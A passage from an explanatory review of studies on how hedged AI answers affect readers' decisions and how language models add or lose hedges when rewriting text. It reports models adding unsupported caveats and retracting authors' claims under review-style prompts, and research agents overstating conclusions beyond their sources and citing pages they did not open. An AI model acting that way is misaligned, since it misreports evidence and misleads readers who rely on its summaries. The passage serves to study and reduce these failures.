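| Version | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Described | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Hedged | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Self-hedged | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| Visible board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

With the generic message, participants accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. The description alone reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, because participants could compare the piece with the target. Well-placed hedges reduced it by another 21 points, to nearly the rate among participants who could see the board. A detail that readers can check may therefore help as much as a hedge. This is a reason to include the grounds for a demoted claim when there are any.

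The effect is clearest on the wrong turns that received a hedge. Readers accepted these 59% of the time with the description alone and 34% of the time with the hedge. Acceptance of right turns, none of which had a hedge, fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

### When the AI chooses its own hedges

A working system has no labels showing which of its moves are wrong, so for the self-hedged version, the researchers asked the model for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. They added a hedge when the entropy of these probabilities exceeded a threshold.

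This rule selected 42 turns, of which 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. That is hardly better than chance, because about 64% of all the turns were wrong. The model's confidence in its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.5 on the turns in this study, which is chance level.

Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the 13 mistakenly hedged right turns fell from 87% to 49%. The researchers did not test whether this second drop was significant. Acceptance of the errors the rule missed rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, as one would expect if readers took a missing hedge as reassurance. With the well-placed hedges, however, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%, so the experiment doesn't settle whether hedging some claims makes readers trust the others more.

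Poelitz and colleagues conclude that self-chosen hedges can do more harm than good. Their data clearly show that these hedges were worse than perfectly placed ones. Participants also separated right moves from wrong ones less well with self-chosen hedges than with the description alone, but that difference could be due to chance. The detectors described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85, fall between self-chosen and perfectly placed hedges in accuracy, and the experiment did not test a detector like them.

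Participants also gave some of the lowest smoothness ratings to the versions that led to the best decisions. They rated the interaction 4.1 out of 5 with the generic message, 3.3 with the well-placed hedges, and 3.0 with the visible board.

### When readers can look up the answer

Participants in the puzzle study could not check answers elsewhere. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on people who could search the web. The study gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, presented as coming from a fictional search engine, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

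Some answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for another ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

Participants who saw first-person hedges still answered correctly more often than those who saw no hedges (72.8% against 63.9%), and they agreed with the AI less often (74.8% against 80.9%). The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, although Poelitz and colleagues cite this study as finding none. The hedges may have helped partly by prompting people to check the answers. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

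The group without AI answers did slightly better still, at 74.2%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing a hedged answer with no answer. The table shows how often participants were correct when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
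| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

These figures can replace the invented values in the earlier calculation of when to assert, hedge or abstain. Compared with no answer, an answer with a first-person hedge raised readers' accuracy by 11.3 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 12.7 points when the answer was wrong. A hedged answer is therefore better than no answer if its chance of being right is above 12.7/(11.3 + 12.7), or about 53%. Compared with an unhedged answer, the hedged answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when right and raised it by 8.4 points when wrong, so hedging is better than asserting if the chance of being right is below 8.4/(3.0 + 8.4), or about 74%. Between 53% and 74%, the first-person hedge is the best of the three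 options.

The impersonal hedge beats no answer only when confidence is above about 76%, and beats a flat answer only when confidence is below about 57%. At every level of confidence, then, either a flat answer or no answer would have served these participants better than the hedge.

All these limits are rough, because the figures come from an exploratory analysis with only four questions in each column, and people may find other kinds of claims harder to check. But the figures show that the case for hedging can depend on how much a particular phrase changes what readers do.

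### Which words readers act on

Readers respond strongly to differences in wording. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". The rate was 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although many people would treat that phrase as equivalent to "I'm pretty sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

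Whether first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is less certain. In the medical experiment, only the first-person group was significantly more accurate than the group without hedges, but its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the impersonal group. First-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system in future (2.9 on a 5-point scale, against 3.4 with impersonal hedges).

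How readers use hedged claims also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

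The same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often in ordinary conversation, so a hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese when prompted to express its certainty, but an estimated 11.7% of its confidently worded answers in Japanese were both wrong and relied on, compared with 7.5% in English. Rathi and colleagues calculated these figures by multiplying the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong by the share that people relied on. The two shares come from different sets of questions, so the product is only an estimate. Still, a developer who translates a set of hedges should test them again on readers of the new language.

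### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Readers may be unable to find a better answer even when a hedge gives them an accurate sense of doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions from one of three models, all now old.

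Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own confidence separated them much better (0.75 to 0.78), but the wording of the explanations didn't convey that confidence.

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with phrases ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers' estimates were higher when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help readers recognise errors. A long explanation after a hedge could therefore undo part of the hedge's effect.

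Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of faithful hedging by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers more reliably, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

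This helps explain why random hedges could improve accuracy in the medical experiment even though well-matched hedges didn't improve it here. The medical participants could search for the answer, while these participants mostly had to rely on their own knowledge. For example, a visitor who can't check the opening year of the Skerry Lamp Museum can only believe the guess or ignore it.

In the same study, people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise. A doctor might still make better use of a hedged medical answer than these participants did, because the doctor can draw on their own knowledge.

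### Numbers, and marks on single words

Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks more precise than "probably". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI tools. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer.

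The same researchers then showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Different groups saw a confidence level (as a label, a percentage or another format), information about sources, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Interviewees had expected to be more forgiving of an error that came with low confidence, but the experiment showed no such lasting benefit. However, it measured impressions of the chatbot, not decisions based on its answers.

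Demotion marks individual claims, so where the doubt appears in an answer also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who saw eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

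Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring each reasoning step made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. More detailed displays of uncertainty can evidently make readers less careful, perhaps because they treat the marks as a substitute for checking. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of position, because the three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. None of them used ordinary hedges such as "probably" within a sentence.

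### Learning from a hedge's track record

People can learn to correct for a confidence signal that is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 answers from an AI that was right half the time. They saw the AI's stated confidence, guessed whether its answer was right, and immediately found out. The table shows how often they guessed correctly.

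| AI's confidence | First 10 answers | Last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, overconfidence and underconfidence did almost no harm. Only the reversed signal remained a serious problem, and 44% of the people who saw it failed to learn the pattern.

Real hedges are harder to learn from than the experiment's confidence scores, which separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (their stated distributions imply an AUROC of about 0.998). Readers can learn that "90%" means 70%, but practice can't make up for scores that separate right from wrong answers poorly. Readers of real hedges also rarely get immediate feedback. Someone who reads that a museum "may have opened in 1974" will probably never find out whether it did.

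### Months of use and longer texts

These experiments were short, typically taking participants about 9 minutes in the learning experiment, 20 in the medical one with hedged answers, and 24 in the puzzle study. A reader who sees "probably" every day for months might learn which hedges to take seriously, or might stop noticing them. Kim, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly, or when a medical question concerns their own symptoms.

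Records of real conversations cover more natural use, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users write next and mostly leave out what users privately believe and later decide. A user who reads a hedged claim and closes the window might have rejected it, checked it elsewhere or accepted it.

Most of the tasks also involved one short answer at a time. Someone reading a report with forty claims, ten of them hedged, may remember a claim but forget the "may" in front of it. None of these experiments compared demotion with deletion directly. To do that, researchers would need to give some readers the hedged report and others the same report without the ten hedged claims, then test later what both groups believe.

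## How hedges are added without reason or lost in rewriting

Text often passes through several rewrites before anyone reads it. A model drafts an answer and revises it, and another model may then summarise it for a report. At every step, a model can add hedges where there is no real doubt or drop hedges that marked real doubt.

### Hedges written for a critic

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. The papers all appeared before ChatGPT, so no chatbot had helped write them. For each revision, the model received one paragraph, a note on where it belonged in the paper, and instructions to revise it so that it would hold up under peer review.

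Liao and colleagues call a change defensive writing if it narrows or questions a claim without support in the material the model has. To measure it, another model read each text and counted three types of unsupported qualification:

- statements about what the results do not show
- doubts that the source doesn't raise, such as a missing check
- vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings"

In the museum example, a defensive version might add a caveat about completeness, which nobody had claimed: "The museum displays 212 lamps, although this does not establish that the collection is complete."

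The table shows some of the results. A claim counts as softened if the model made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted if the model wrote that it was false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, asked only to polish | The same, asked to withstand review | Claims softened under review | Claims retracted under review |
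|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added the most qualifications and was the only model to retract more than 1% of the authors' claims. It also added the most when it wrote new paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, although that prompt didn't mention review.

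### What triggers the extra hedges

The wording of the request strongly affected how many claims the model retracted. GPT-6 Astra retracted 9.5% of the claims when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, but only 0.8% when asked to maximise the chance of acceptance, even though the stakes were the same.

GPT-6 Astra added unsupported qualifications even when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. It added 0.61 per 100 words when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, compared with 0.77 when asked for one that would withstand review. When asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, it added 0.39.

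The effect was stronger in another test, in which each model revised a paragraph to address weaknesses it had listed itself. After one round, three recent GPT versions had retracted 11% to 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%.

The paragraphs and their evidence were the same under every request, so the number of hedges should have changed little if hedging depended only on how doubtful a claim was. But a request to check a text may lead a model to detect real problems that it misses when asked to polish.

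### Sound retractions, redundant qualifications

To find out whether the caution was justified, two PhD students compared some of the rewrites with the full papers. They checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's responses to the request about reviewers' concerns and agreed that the model had retracted 18 of them. Both considered 13 of these retractions warranted and one unnecessary, and they disagreed or had other verdicts on the remaining four. None of the 18 was a claim that both students thought the paper supported.

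In one case, the added hedge was warranted. The paper attributed a result to some data sets being simpler, and GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparisons did not establish this. The students agreed, because the paper never separated the effect of text length from the effects of the texts' other characteristics.

The automatic tracker marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, far more than the students did, so the retraction rates in the table may be too high. However, two other models that repeated the tracking on a sample also found the most retractions in GPT-6 Astra's rewrites.

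The added qualifications did less well. The students examined 60 from three models and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is true but adds nothing for a careful reader, often because the original paragraph already stated the limit. Deleting all 60 would remove at least 16 that belonged in the text.

### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

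Liao and colleagues also had two models score the rewrites from 1 to 10. GPT-6 Astra's versions that addressed reviewers' concerns scored 1.2 points higher overall than its polished versions. When the researchers removed only the unsupported qualifications from such rewrites by four models, the overall score fell by 0.8 points on average. The drop was larger when the edit removed more words, so part of it may reflect lost content.

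Four PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's polished and defensive versions of 20 paragraphs without knowing where the texts came from. They rated the polished versions easier to read (5.8 versus 5.1 on a 7-point scale) and thought the authors sounded more certain in them (4.4 versus 3.4 out of 5). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the hedges didn't stop them from understanding the text.

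Four readers are too few to represent readers in general, and the two versions differed in more than their hedges. The disagreement still matters, because an AI grader with these preferences could train a model to add redundant hedges.

### From "may" to "is"

When a model rewrites a text, it can also make the claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call any change in how certain a claim sounds, up or down, "certainty distortion". They had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and rewrite them for a newspaper. The same models paraphrased and simplified 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports.

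GPT-5.4-mini then compared each output with its source and judged which sounded more certain. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as no change. Its judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical rater's did.

The share of outputs with changed certainty ranged from 12.5% (GPT-5.4-nano simplifying X-ray reports) to 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writing news). Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific texts and lowered it more often in the medical ones.

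The models were especially likely to strengthen tentative claims. Four of the five raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the scientific findings that had sounded least certain. A rewrite is therefore likely to strengthen a claim that was deliberately marked as uncertain.

Most of the changes were slight. If we count only clear differences, the models changed between 4.3% and 15.6% of the news sentences. But small changes can add up. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of X-ray sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In the scientific texts, though, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

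Shortening explains part of the loss, because a model can save words by dropping a hedge. But several models raised the certainty of about half the news sentences whose length they changed by at most one word. The models' beliefs about the scientific claims hardly correlated with the changes in certainty, so they don't seem to have been correcting the sources from their own knowledge.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the news sentences, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two models were close on the X-ray sentences (27% and 29%). GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the news sentences, and it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

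### Research agents that smooth over the evidence

Research agents search the web and combine many sources into a long report. The report can lose uncertainty even if no source contains a hedge such as "may", because the doubt often lies in a condition or in a disagreement between sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a conclusion smoothed if the sources support part of it but not its full strength or scope.

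Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice for each one, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then decides on the smallest repair that would make the conclusion fit the evidence:

1. no change
2. an added caveat
3. a change to something important, such as the scope or confidence
4. a substantially narrower or mixed conclusion
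5. a different conclusion

One conclusion that scored 5 said a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differ between institutions. According to the sources, the method reduced the problem, but performance still got worse as the differences grew.

The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions. For every system and question set, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%.

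These percentages depend heavily on the judge. One of the researchers scored a sample by hand and gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or more. Two other judge models gave higher scores than the main one but ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order.

Agents may miss conditions because they don't read the pages they cite. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of its cited documents and relied on search excerpts for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 fetched the full page for only 2%, though the researchers couldn't see how much text its search tool had already supplied.

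### One guess, three rewrites

An invented example shows how a guess can end up stated as fact. The Skerry Lamp Museum opened in 1988, but the first model in the sequence lacks this information.

| Stage | Text | Status of the year |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | The museum may have opened in 1974, but that year is a guess. | Marked as a guess |
| Summary | The museum, which may date from 1974, displays 212 lighthouse lamps. | Hedged, but no longer identified as a guess |
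| Report | Opened in 1974, the museum displays 212 lighthouse lamps. | Stated as fact |
| Second model's answer | The museum is older than the harbour museum, which opened in 1980. | Hidden premise |

The hedge disappears in the report, but the summary had already made it easier to lose. The summary's "may" could reflect a disagreement between historians, or a writer might take it for a stylistic habit and drop it. By the last stage, the wrong year has led to another false claim and no longer appears in the text, so readers can't check it there.

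*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of handoff, in which one component makes a decision while still uncertain and passes on only the result, which the next component treats as settled. The second model in the example can't tell from the report that the year is uncertain.

A checker that compared each text only with the one before it would approve the last answer, because the report supports it. It would have to compare the answer with the original guess to detect the error. This is a reason to store the status label with the claim instead of relying on the claim's wording.

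Writing every summary from the original material would also help. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what is lost when AI agents work in a chain, each passing notes to the next. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. The proposed explanation is that notes contain conclusions but not the observations behind them. In the museum's case, the missing observation is that the first model gave three different years in ten attempts.

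### Checks and prompts that help

An editor can catch needless hedges by asking what evidence supports each one and whether the text has already made the same point. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, applied similar criteria to reports that GPT-6.1 Sol expanded from 25 short business drafts. Another model checked the results. When GPT-6.1 Sol had no special instructions, it added 59 defensive claims across the reports.

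The instruction "Avoid defensive writing" reduced these to 7, but unsupported facts in the reports rose from 2 to 51. The model sometimes replaced a denial with a positive statement that answered the same imagined objection. For example, the draft about one project gave only a target for processing time, and the model added that employee readiness was essential to the project.

Chang got better results by separating the tasks. One agent listed possible objections, another selected those that an ordinary reader might raise, and a third wrote the report without seeing the rejected ones. The reports contained two defensive claims and no unsupported facts, and kept 93% of the draft's claims. But simply telling the model that it need not consider doubts absent from the draft worked about as well. It added one defensive claim and kept 96% of the draft's claims. The three-agent system is mainly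 useful when a report has to answer some objections.

To catch lost hedges, a developer can check whether each claim in the rewrite sounds more certain than it did in the original. Searching for words such as "may" isn't enough, because a model can also strengthen a claim by changing "suggested by" to "evidenced by".

Prompts only partly prevented the loss. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 51% to 40% for scientific sentences and from 64% to 42% for news sentences. The models then raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the average bias nearly vanished even though the certainty of many individual claims still changed.

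Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving research agents the full text of the cited documents and adding instructions to state conditions, report disagreements and avoid unjustified conclusive language. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
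| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped somewhat, but together they cut the share by more than half. An agent told to mention conditions can do so only if it has read the conditions.

The score penalises overstatement but not redundant hedges, so it doesn't measure whether the instructions also made the agents write defensively. They may have, because a request for scientific accuracy was enough to trigger defensive writing in GPT-6 Astra. A developer who adds such instructions should therefore count needless hedges in the new reports as well as overstated conclusions.
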